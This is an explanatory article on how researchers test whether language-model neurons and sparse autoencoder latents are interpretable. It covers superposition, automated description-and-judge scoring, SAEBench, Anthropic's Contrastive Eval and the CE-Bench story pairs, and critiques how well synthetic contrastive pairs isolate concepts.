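# Evaluating neuron and sparse autoencoder interpretability with contrastive synthetic datasets

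## What is being tested when a neuron or latent is called interpretable?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the individual numbers stand for. They can check a guess by running the model on two texts that differ in a single concept and seeing whether the number changes. Contrastive synthetic datasets are collections of such texts, and other language models now write most of them. Researchers use these datasets to evaluate neurons, which belong to the model itself, and latents, which belong to a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on the model's internal numbers.

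### Neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a single unit in one of the layers and has one activation per token. The neuron is active, or fires, when that activation is clearly above zero.

Some neurons fire for one recognisable thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of neurons in image models that detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a very small language model with 512 neurons and found one that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and a unit that responds to a single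 concept monosemantic.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles. According to the hypothesis, a network gives each concept its own direction and represents more concepts than it has neurons. This causes interference, because one active concept looks like faint activity in several others. The interference is small if most concepts are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When they were rare, it began to store more than two.

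The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition and polysemanticity are different, and a neuron can indeed have several meanings without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues support this with an example. Suppose one on/off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally likely situations, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires only in situation A, the model is certain there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favors the lower loss, and therefore the neuron with two meanings. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues gave up trying to train models with neurons that each had one meaning, and they decompose the activations after training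 instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder does the decomposing. Its encoder turns the model's activation vector *x* into a longer vector *h*, with one entry per latent, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *h*. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the standard version as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions (plus a constant), each weighted by how strongly its latent fires. Training minimises

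$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations.

In a made-up example with two dimensions and three latents, the latents' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same directions, and the biases are zero. For *x* = (2, 0.2), the encoder computes 2, −0.83 and −1.17, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving *h* = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), so the squared error is 0.04. The activations sum to 2, so with λ = 0.1 the sparsity penalty is 0.2 and the loss is 0.24. Three concepts share two dimensions here, and as long as only one is present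 at a time, ReLU removes the interference by zeroing the other two latents.

One latent is active in this example. An autoencoder's L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser autoencoder. Real autoencoders are much bigger than this one. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents, and Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders with L0 values from about 20 to 1,000.

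The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it has no term for meaning. The latents also can't be checked against the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of them. Whether a latent stands for anything a person would recognise therefore has to be tested separately.

### The standard test

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work adapts. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes, describes the steps. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, picked the 20 on which it fired most strongly. GPT-4 read these texts along with the activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another instance of GPT-4, the judge, then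 received only the description and evaluation text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The scores were mostly poor. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of the work. The low scores could mean that the neurons have no simple meaning or that GPT-4 failed to find it, and the scores alone don't show which. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to latents. One latent, described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description.

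Predicting a number for every token is slow and expensive. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI proposed an easier task called detection, in which the judge reads whole passages and picks out the ones that activate the latent. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) justify the change by arguing that latents are sparse, meaning they are zero almost everywhere. The main thing to predict is therefore whether a latent fires at all, so a good description should work as a yes/no classifier.

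SAEBench also uses detection to measure interpretability. It is a widely used suite of automatic tests for sparse autoencoders, with eight metrics at its publication in 2025. Besides interpretability, they cover reconstruction, how well single latents match known concepts, and how cleanly an autoencoder separates one concept from another. The reliability of the scores is disputed, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits the suite. For the interpretability metric, Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 latents and collect their activations over two million tokens of text. GPT-4o mini writes a description of each latent from passages that activate it. The judge then gets 14 shuffled passages: two with the highest activations, two drawn with a probability that rises with activation, and ten at random. The score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly. Papers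 still use this method, including *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

If the latent does not activate on any of the ten random passages, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71, without reading the description. A score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

The judge is probably no longer the weakest part of the procedure. *C²R* (2026), which has a GPT-5-mini judge predict activation on 15 unseen texts per latent, reports a 97.3% match rate between that judge and human annotators. The test's omissions seem more worrying. For example, it covers only the conditions under which a latent fires, not the latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent with a detection score of 0.6 that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs.

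### Three questions in one score

Even on the input side, a single score can conflate whether the latent fires only on the concept, whether it fires on all instances of the concept, and whether the description is right. Bricken and colleagues call the first property specificity and the second sensitivity.

Bricken and colleagues could measure both specificity and sensitivity for a latent that fires on Arabic script, because Arabic has its own blocks of Unicode characters and a program can find every instance. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5, so the latent is quite specific, at least when it fires strongly. Its sensitivity is less consistent. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic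 definite article, and another latent fired in exactly those places. Most concepts don't have their own character set, though, and Bricken and colleagues mention text about fantasy games as something that no simple program could pick out.

Without such a program, researchers have tended to fall back on the texts that activate a latent most. For example, a latent might fire only on roses, tulips and daisies, and not on other flowers such as orchids and lilies. The twenty texts with the highest activations would all mention roses, tulips or daisies. A language model might then describe the latent as "mentions of flowers", and anyone who read the twenty texts would agree. The researcher can't learn anything from the absence of orchids, because the list includes only texts on which the latent fires strongly. A passage about orchids has an activation of zero, so it ranks at the bottom with millions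 of passages on unrelated topics such as tax law.

Held-out passages rarely reveal what a latent misses. Suppose one random passage in a hundred mentions a flower, and the latent fails to activate on 40% of those. Each random passage then has a 0.4% chance of containing a miss, and a batch of ten has about a 4% chance. In the other 96% of tests, a competent judge given the description "mentions of flowers" classifies all 14 passages correctly, so the latent gets a perfect interpretability score even though its sensitivity to flowers is only 0.6.

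The description "roses, tulips and daisies" would have fit this latent exactly, so the fault may lie with the description rather than the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) argue in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that this depends on the kind of unit. A neuron is part of the model, so if it doesn't match its description, the description is wrong. But a latent is only a learned approximation of something in the model, so the latent itself may be defective.

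Feature absorption is a known mechanism for defects of this kind, and it follows from the training loss. Every orchid is a flower, so if the autoencoder has both an "orchid" latent and a "flower" latent, firing both on the word "orchid" gives a higher loss than firing one. Training therefore favours an "orchid" latent that also carries the flower direction and a "flower" latent that doesn't fire on "orchid". Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of them and skip an arbitrary 5%.

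Tian and colleagues looked at 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9 and found that 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of new texts resembling their activating examples. Most of the latents did fine on this measure, but their high scores did not distinguish them from the ones that didn't.

Top-activating texts can also mislead about whether a latent activates only on the concept it is named for. Anthropic researchers named one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet after the Golden Gate Bridge. The name fits its strongest activations, but *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the latent activates, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

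A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets the strictest standard, requiring the neuron to fire on every text that refers to the described concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions of GPT-2 neurons had high error rates by that standard.

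### What contrast adds

The flower latent's misses went undetected because the researcher started from activations and then looked for a concept. With contrastive data, the researcher starts from the concept. They write a text about orchids because orchids are flowers, regardless of what the latent does, and then measure the latent's activation on it. An activation of zero reveals a miss.

The second half of the pair concerns specificity. A passage about roses and a random passage about tax law differ in hundreds of ways, and a latent that separates them could be responding to gardens, romance or short words. "She carried the roses into the kitchen" and "She carried the plates into the kitchen" differ in one word, so if the latent fires only on the first, the concept is a much better candidate for the cause. These sentences form a minimal pair, a contrastive pair whose texts are as alike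 as possible apart from the concept. "She rose from the table" is a harder test. It is a close negative, which shares a word form with the positive examples but lacks the concept, and a latent that fires on it is probably tracking spelling. EleutherAI had already noted that randomly sampled counterexamples only weakly test whether a description is too broad.

The same logic applies to images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) changes a single attribute in an image and tests whether the latents matched to that attribute respond in the right direction.

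The inference depends on how well the pair isolates the concept being tested. "Roses" and "plates" also differ in how often they occur and which words usually appear near them, so one pair is weak evidence. A whole dataset can have the same flaw if its writer has habits that recur across pairs. Writing thousands of careful pairs by hand is slow, so Anthropic's Contrastive Eval (2024) and CE-Bench (2025) use text generated by language models.

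In this field, "synthetic data" can mean artificial text or artificial activations. Elhage and colleagues used artificial activations. They drew feature values at random, setting each to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise picking a number between 0 and 1, and fed these straight into a toy network. Researchers know the true features in such data because they made them. With synthetic text, only the input is artificial. A real language model processes it and produces real activations, and the researcher knows for certain only the instructions given to the generator, the model that wrote the text.

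## How are minimal pairs written by a language model used to test latents?

Researchers used contrastive pairs to study language long before they used them to test latents. Linguists, dataset authors and paid editors wrote those earlier pairs, and their rules about what to hold fixed are still a good guide for writing new ones.

### Pairs made by people

Grammar allows the tightest control. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". It tests whether a language model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Length and word choice also affect a sentence's probability, so the two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Linguists wrote the templates, and a script filled them in from a list of just over 3,000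 words. Some of the sentences are silly, but both sentences in a pair are equally silly, so this cancels out. Twenty people judged a sample from each type of contrast, and their majority vote matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time. The equal-length rule makes ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can fill in) hard to illustrate, so BLiMP covers only special cases of it.

Meaning is harder to control. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite film reviews so that negative ones became positive and vice versa. The rewritten review had to fit its new label and stay coherent, and editors were told to avoid unnecessary changes. Two editors rewrote each review. Of the positions that either editor changed, both changed about 42% in reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16% in the longest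 reviews. So people following the same instructions disagree about the smallest sufficient change, and they disagree more on longer texts. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) finds that real edits are also often incomplete, changing only some of the features that indicate the label.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, wanted experts, preferably the people who had built the dataset, to make small edits that change a test item's correct answer. The experts do this without looking at any model's output, because otherwise the edits drift towards that model's particular weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues thought automating the edits would be very difficult, since a program that can change the correct answer usually has to be able to do the task already. That was a good objection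 in 2020, but by 2024 language models could do many such tasks, and a researcher could ask one for a sarcastic sentence and a similar sentence without the sarcasm.

### The Contrastive Eval

Anthropic's interpretability team turned this into a test for latents called the Contrastive Eval, which Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) presented as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*. The team had been looking for latents that captured something about the difference between two prompts by picking out those active on only one of them. Often the latents they found didn't capture the difference. Like the flower latent in the previous section, they would fire on one example of their apparent concept and not on another. The team wanted to measure how bad this problem was.

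The test starts with a list of about a hundred concepts. Some are ordinary things or topics, such as "apples" and "the color blue". Others concern grammar or code, such as "imbalanced parentheses in code". Many are much more abstract, including "a false equivalence", "the benefit of hindsight" and "pretending to like food you don't like".

For each concept, a language model writes two sentences. The first has to involve the concept. The second has to leave it out but otherwise stay as similar as possible in content, wording and structure. Any other concept in one sentence should also appear in the other. The prompt includes no instructions about tone or length.

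The test then uses latents that are active on only one of the two sentences. For each latent, a judge reads text fragments that activate it, with the top tokens and their activation values marked, and has to say which of the two new sentences also activates it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the published prompt, the slot for the "positive" sentence comes first. Anthropic presumably shuffled the order in practice, since a judge that tended to answer "1" would otherwise score higher.

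The judge's prompt contains neither the concept nor a description of the latent. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue for leaving descriptions out because a score based on a description also depends on how well the description is written. They trace their approach partly to a test for image models called two-alternative forced choice, in which people see two images and choose the one that strongly activates a given unit. The Contrastive Eval has the same form but uses sentences instead of images and a language model instead of a person.

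Lindsey and colleagues summarise the judge's answers in two ways. One is raw accuracy, the share of correct answers. The other gives more weight to strong activations:

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i}{a_i^{\max}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the judge gets case *i* right and 0 otherwise, $a_i$ is the latent's activation on the sentence where it fires, and $a_i^{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data.

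The weighting matters because weak activations are harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose gave people five text fragments, four of which activated a latent, and asked them to find the odd one out. People found it 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the fragments came from the top tenth of the latent's activations. A weighted score will therefore usually be higher than a raw one. Weighting is reasonable if strong activations matter most to the model, but it also hides some of the difficulty of interpreting weak activations, which is part of what the test was meant to measure.

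### Two invented pairs

Suppose the concept is "the color blue" and the generator writes "Maria hung the blue coat by the door" and "Maria hung the green coat by the door". Four latents might respond like this:

| The latent's examples show | Fires on | Activation ÷ maximum | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue objects | Blue sentence | 0.6 | Right |
| Green objects | Green sentence | 0.5 | Right |
| Clothes | Blue sentence | 0.1 | Wrong |
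| Doors | Both sentences | – | Not tested |

Raw accuracy is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Weighted accuracy is (0.6 + 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 92%.

The "clothes" latent has the same defect as the flower latent. It fires on one coat but not the other, and its examples don't show why. The judge can only guess, so its accuracy over many such latents will be close to 50%, which is how the test detects the defect. But if the latent had missed both coats, it would have been inactive on both sentences and would not have been tested. The Contrastive Eval can't detect such misses because it never checks whether a latent fires where it should.

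The "green" latent also counts as a success, although the concept was blue. This is fine because its examples predict where it fires.

Suppose the concept is sarcasm, and the generator writes "Oh great, another three-hour meeting, exactly what I needed" and "I have another three-hour meeting today". The second sentence isn't sarcastic, but it is also three words shorter and lacks the opening exclamation and the mock enthusiasm. One latent might fire on "Oh" at the start of a sentence, another on praise and a third on the phrase "what I needed". All three would be active only on the first sentence, and a competent judge who had seen their examples would predict all three correctly. The score for this pair would be 100% even if the autoencoder had no latent for sarcasm.

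A more careful writer could keep the sarcastic remark the same and change the situation, so that Tom says "What lovely weather" as hail breaks the windows in one sentence and as the sun comes out in the other. But then latents for hail and sunshine will respond instead.

Extra differences like these probably make the test easier, because they add latents for particular words and phrases, whose examples are easy to read. The same autoencoder could therefore get different scores on two sets of pairs written for the same concepts. Comparing autoencoders on one fixed set of pairs is safer, but the scores still depend on which kinds of latent the extra differences add.

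### Which concepts allow a true minimal pair?

A writer can remove a concept on its own only if nothing else in the sentence implies it. Concrete things and simple properties come closest to meeting this condition. For example, a writer can change apples to pears or a 7 to an 8. Even then, the language model can't follow its instructions exactly, because swapping "blue" for "green" adds a concept that the first sentence lacked. Deleting "blue" avoids this but shortens the sentence and removes the mention of colour. Some grammatical and programming concepts are easier to isolate. Deleting one bracket unbalances the parentheses in a line of code, although it also changes the length.

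Anthropic's list also includes "an incorrect statement", a concept that a minimal pair can fail to isolate. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, and replacing Sydney with Canberra makes it true. The sentences differ in only one word, but most of the latents that separate them will be about Sydney or Canberra. Falsehood would stand out only across many pairs about different facts, as the one difference they all shared. The Contrastive Eval doesn't use that information because it scores each latent on each pair separately.

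Minimal pairs are even harder to write for concepts that belong to a whole argument, such as the false equivalence in "One man parked badly and the other robbed a bank, so they are equally guilty." Adding "not" before "equally guilty" removes the false equivalence, but it also reverses the speaker's opinion, and the new sentence is still about equivalence. Foreshadowing needs a later event, which is hard to fit into a single sentence. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses short stories instead of sentences and does not use a judge. The list of concepts also includes "the end of a sentence", and a second sentence without that concept would have to break off in the middle.

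Whether a pair is good enough also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, argue that a control has to preserve whatever should stay the same according to the claim. A latent claimed to track a grammatical contrast should still track it when the nouns and verbs change, but a latent for one particular word doesn't have to stay active when that word is replaced. The coat sentences are therefore a reasonable first test for "the color blue", but they can't distinguish a latent for the colour from a latent for the word "blue". That would take a pair with "navy" or "the color of a clear sky".

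### How Anthropic checked the test

The team needed such a test because other researchers had proposed new autoencoder designs that reconstructed activations better at the same L0, but this didn't prove that the latents were more interpretable. Some of the designs optimise L0 more directly than the standard penalty does, so they might simply be better at getting a good L0.

A second test, the Sort Eval, checks whether latents can be told apart. The judge sees the strongest examples of two latents, then one further example, and picks the latent more likely to fire on it. Anthropic designed it partly because autoencoders contain clusters of latents that seem to mean nearly the same thing but fire in different contexts.

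The team had no set of latents with known interpretability to check either test against, so they used the autoencoder's evaluation loss, which is the reconstruction loss plus the sparsity loss. They trained standard autoencoders with different numbers of latents and different amounts of data, plotted many candidate metrics against the loss, and kept three that tracked it reasonably well, including the Sort Eval on random pairs of latents and the unweighted Contrastive Eval.

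This check assumes that lower loss means better latents, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as a strong prior from earlier experience. The tests were therefore accepted because they agreed with the loss, which has no term for meaning. I think that is defensible within one design, where more data and more latents plausibly improve everything together.

 Comparing different designs is a further step, because there the loss is exactly what the team didn't trust.

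The comparison covered six variants, with about 260,000 latents in the standard configuration and Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. The newer designs did better than the standard one but differed little from each other. Lindsey and colleagues warn against reading much into these small differences, because the tests probably aren't precise enough to distinguish designs that perform so similarly. They suggest choosing on other grounds, such as ease of use and how well a design scales.

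A weak judge may be part of the reason. When the judge can't interpret a latent's examples, its answers move towards chance for good and bad autoencoders alike, and the gap between their scores shrinks. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out task, where chance is 20%, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tried, scored only 27%, and its scores had the lowest correlation with human ones. A stronger judge might therefore improve the resolution of the Contrastive Eval, but it wouldn't fix badly matched pairs.

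Anthropic continued to use automatic tests of this kind. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but have latents that read from one layer and contribute to the output of several. They used automatic evaluations to estimate how strongly an ordinary neuron has to fire before it is about as interpretable as one of these latents.

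### Predicting a difference and detecting a concept

The score is the share of cases in which the judge can use a latent's examples to predict which sentence in a pair activates the latent. The concept list makes the pairs differ in varied ways. The judge isn't told which concept a pair was written for, and matching a latent for "Oh" to the sentence that starts with "Oh" counts as correct even in a sarcasm pair. A high score on the sarcasm pairs therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has a sarcasm latent.

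This makes the test fairly tolerant of bad pairs. If the generator fails to remove the sarcasm, or removes half the sentence with it, the judge's question still has a correct answer, because the latent's measured activation determines that answer. A test that took the concept as the correct answer would mark latents wrongly whenever the generator made a mistake. The drawback is that the Contrastive Eval can't be used to identify which concepts an autoencoder has found. It also leaves out every latent that none of the sentences activates, whereas SAEBench draws its latents without using a concept list.

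Gardner and colleagues argue that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong somewhere, but a success can't confirm that it is right everywhere, because nobody can write all the nearby examples. Similarly, a latent that separates "blue coat" from "green coat" might respond to blue things, to the word "blue" or to the phrase "blue coat", and this pair can't distinguish between those possibilities.

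In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) ran the tightly controlled BLiMP pairs through six language models and their sparse autoencoders. For each latent, they subtracted its activation on the grammatical sentence from its activation on the ungrammatical one and averaged over all tokens and pairs. They treated the latents with the largest differences as candidate detectors of grammatical errors.

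Hardy and Padó then set the candidates to zero and measured how the probability of each sentence changed. Removing a real error detector should make ungrammatical sentences more probable and barely change the probability of grammatical ones. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 candidates raised the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 on average, but also that of the grammatical sentences by 0.23. Across 13 grammatical phenomena and six models, only one phenomenon in one model met all three of their criteria with statistical significance. Most of the candidates seem to affect the probability of sentences in general. Hardy and Padó also allow for other explanations. Their score may have picked the wrong latents, the autoencoders may have failed to recover the right ones, or the models may spread error detection over several layers.

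## How were the CE-Bench contrastive stories built?

For CE-Bench, Gulko and colleagues had a language model write 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 everyday subjects. The BLiMP pairs that Hardy and Padó used are so tightly matched that a script could write them, and CE-Bench gives up most of that control to cover a wider range of subjects. An autoencoder's score depends on how its latents respond to the two stories in each pair. Gulko and colleagues built the benchmark mainly so that scoring would not need a judge. They took the idea partly from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, which compares a model's activations on responses that show opposing character traits, such as "evil" and "helpful".

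### Choosing the subjects

The stories' subjects come from Wikidata, a free database with entries on everything from household objects to individual asteroids and scientific papers. Gulko and colleagues collected over 117 million entries and used rule-based filters to discard anything too obscure, abstract or ambiguous for an average English speaker. About 16,000 entries remained. The team drew 1,000 of these at random and reviewed them by hand for quality and clarity.

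Anthropic's list of about a hundred concepts contains whatever the team thought of. A random draw from a large catalogue is less likely to favour concepts that researchers expect autoencoders to handle well. With ten times as many subjects, the overall score also depends less on any one of them. But the catalogue has its own bias. The subjects that Gulko and colleagues mention (computer, atomic nucleus, digital signal, elder brother and majority) are all nouns, and a filter against abstraction would probably exclude concepts on Anthropic's list like "the benefit of hindsight".

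The filters select familiar subjects. Gulko and colleagues describe no criterion for whether a subject has an opposite or comes in degrees, although the prompts are written as if both were true of every subject.

### The four prompts

The generator was GPT-4.1, and it wrote five pairs for each subject. Every pair took four prompts:

1. Describe the subject "in its high, extreme form".
2. Describe the exact opposite of the subject, without using the subject's name.
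3. Write a short story that fits the first description.
4. Rewrite that story to fit the second description.

The first two prompts also ask for brief, specific and realistic answers, and they share two examples. "Angry" becomes "extremely mad, furious, and enraged" in the first prompt and "very calm, peaceful, and relaxed" in the second. "Active" becomes "extremely vibrant, energetic, and lively", and then "very inactive, lethargic, sluggish, and lazy". (That last one nearly breaks the rule against using the subject's name, since "inactive" contains "active".)

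The procedure makes sense for an adjective like "angry". The first story might be about a man who shouts at a waiter because his soup is cold. The rewrite might keep the man, the waiter and the soup but change his temper, so that he eats with a smile. The ban on the word "angry" stops the generator from describing the opposite as "not angry", which could put the same word in both stories. Asking for a rewrite also helps, because a new story would probably have different characters and plot.

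However, none of the prompts includes an instruction to leave everything else unchanged. Anthropic's prompt for the Contrastive Eval includes one, and Kaushik and colleagues gave their human editors a similar instruction.

### The Apex Computer and the Null Device

Gulko and colleagues include one finished pair, for the subject "computer". The subject came with a short definition, apparently from Wikidata, of a general-purpose device for performing arithmetic or logical operations. The generator's first description turned this into an ultra-fast machine with an enormous memory. Its second describes a powerless "object" that can't calculate, remember anything or respond.

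The stories follow these descriptions. In the first, the Apex Computer wakes up, works on genome patterns, the weather and much else, and answers people's questions before they finish asking. In the second, the Null Device sits in a corner and can't add two numbers.

The intended attribute is presumably computing power. Here is what else differs:

| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the device | Apex Computer | Null Device |
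| Uses of the word "computer" | 2 | 0 |
| Length | 113 words in 7 sentences | 91 words in 8 sentences |
| Uses of "no", "not", "nor", "nothing" and "never" | 2 | 9 |
| Setting | A "data metropolis" | A dusty corner |
| Other topics | Genomes, the cosmos, weather, supply networks, cryptography, molecules | None of these |
| People | Researchers, engineers and "dreamers" connect to the device | Researchers and engineers ignore it |
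| Mood | Triumphant | Bleak |
| Wording copied from the prompt | "In its high, extreme form" | None |

Both stories do mention data, memory, questions, researchers and engineers, so the rewrite preserved part of the original. Some differences are hard to avoid, because a story about a useless device will need some negation. But the Null Device could have been in the data metropolis, and the first story didn't have to mention genomes.

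The copied wording is clearly a mistake. The generator copied the phrase "in its high, extreme form" from the first prompt into its description. That description became part of the third prompt, and the phrase ended up in the last sentence of the story. The second prompt doesn't contain the phrase, so the second story has nothing like it. If this happened in many pairs, a latent that fires on the phrase would separate the stories for many unrelated subjects.

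The difference in length, which was already present in the 61-word and 33-word descriptions, probably does less harm. CE-Bench averages each latent's activation over all the tokens in a story, so a longer story doesn't automatically produce a larger average. But averaging doesn't remove differences in wording or topic. Latents for genetics, negation or neglected objects could all activate differently on these two stories, and CE-Bench takes its contrastive score from whichever latent differs most.

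### What is the pair meant to isolate?

Gulko and colleagues describe the contrast in two ways. They write in the introduction that the stories in a pair "differ only in a targeted semantic attribute", and in the dataset section that the stories "diverge significantly in perspective, context, or implication" but remain about the same entity. The computer pair clearly doesn't fit the first description. It fits the second better, except that the entity also changes.

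This exception is a problem for the benchmark's hypothesis. Gulko and colleagues expect latents for the contrasted attributes to respond differently to the two stories, while latents for the subject's "core identity" remain stable. A latent for computers should therefore fire about equally on both stories. But the second story was prompted as the opposite of a computer, with the word banned, and it never calls the Null Device a computer. Even a good computer latent would probably fire much more on the first story.

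In an earlier version of the paper, from September 2025, Gulko and colleagues expected the latents associated with a subject to respond differently to the two stories, and did not mention a stable identity. This earlier hypothesis fits the prompts better. The prompts and the computer pair are the same in both versions, so the hypothesis changed without any visible change in how the stories were made.

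The Apex Computer and Null Device stories differ both in who or what does the work and in how well it goes, so a latent that separates them might be tracking either difference. Simpler pairs can vary one at a time. "The computer sorted the letters by noon" and "The clerk sorted the letters by noon" differ only in who or what does the sorting. "The computer sorted the letters in a second" and "The computer sorted the letters in a month" differ only in speed.

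Lamsiyah and colleagues list CE-Bench's stories as one way to test whether a latent is specific to the property in its description. Such a test has to rule out similar descriptions, and the computer pair rules out very few.

### Nouns without opposites

Both examples in the prompts are adjectives that come in degrees. A person can be slightly or extremely angry, and calm is a reasonable opposite. Most nouns don't work like this. The opposite of an elder brother could be a younger brother, an elder sister or an only child, and the opposite of an atomic nucleus is even less clear. The "high, extreme form" of a nucleus is also unclear, since the generator could make it extremely heavy, dense or unstable. "Majority" has an opposite, "minority", although it's a rather abstract word to have passed the filters.

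When a noun has no natural scale, the generator has to supply one. For "computer" it used a scale from powerful to useless, which would work for almost anything, including brothers and digital signals. If the generator often used that scale, stories about many of the thousand subjects would test much the same contrast, and the dataset would be less varied than its number of subjects suggests.

A subject's name doesn't identify the contrast. Someone who knows only that a pair belongs to "elder brother" can't tell whether it contrasts age, sex or kindness, and the five pairs for that subject might not all contrast the same thing. The two descriptions are the best record of the intended contrast.

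### The order of writing, and who checked the stories

The negative story is always the rewrite, so any habit the generator has when rewriting, such as cutting details, will show up repeatedly on the negative side. Averaging over 5,000 pairs tends to remove accidental differences that vary from subject to subject, like the genomes in the computer story, but not a consistent difference between first drafts and rewrites. Gulko and colleagues could have avoided the problem by having the generator write the negative story first in half of the pairs, which would also have let them measure how much the order matters.

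Gulko and colleagues report no check of the 10,000 finished stories, so it is also unclear how many came out as intended. Their introduction mentions "human validation", but the only review they describe is of the subjects, before the stories existed.

Reading every pair would be a big job, about a million words if the computer stories are of typical length. A sample would be enough, and Warstadt and colleagues had people judge a sample of the BLiMP pairs for the same reason. One person could read two hundred pairs, about 40,000 words, in a few days. If 5% of those pairs were faulty, the true rate would probably be within about three percentage points of that. The reader would also have a good chance of noticing leaked prompt wording, which is visible even in the one pair that Gulko and colleagues chose to print.

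### The case for the design

The dataset and code are public, so anyone can test a new autoencoder on the same stories used to test earlier ones. Researchers can also inspect the stories and fix or remove bad ones.

Scoring takes little compute because there are no descriptions to write or judge. A researcher runs the stories through the language model and the autoencoder, then calculates the scores with arithmetic. GPT-4.1 wrote every story, so Gulko and colleagues' description of the benchmark as "fully LLM-free" applies only to the scoring. They acknowledge that the results may be biased towards GPT-4.1's style.

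Their other argument for dropping the judge is that its answers vary from run to run. They do, but the variation seems to be small. For the audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin ran SAEBench's interpretability test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.5% of the average. Chanin calculated that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is enough to be reliable.

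A test without a judge avoids any bias that a judge has on every run, which repeating the runs would not reveal. It also doesn't depend on a company continuing to offer a particular model. Still, low cost looks like a better reason to use CE-Bench than low noise.

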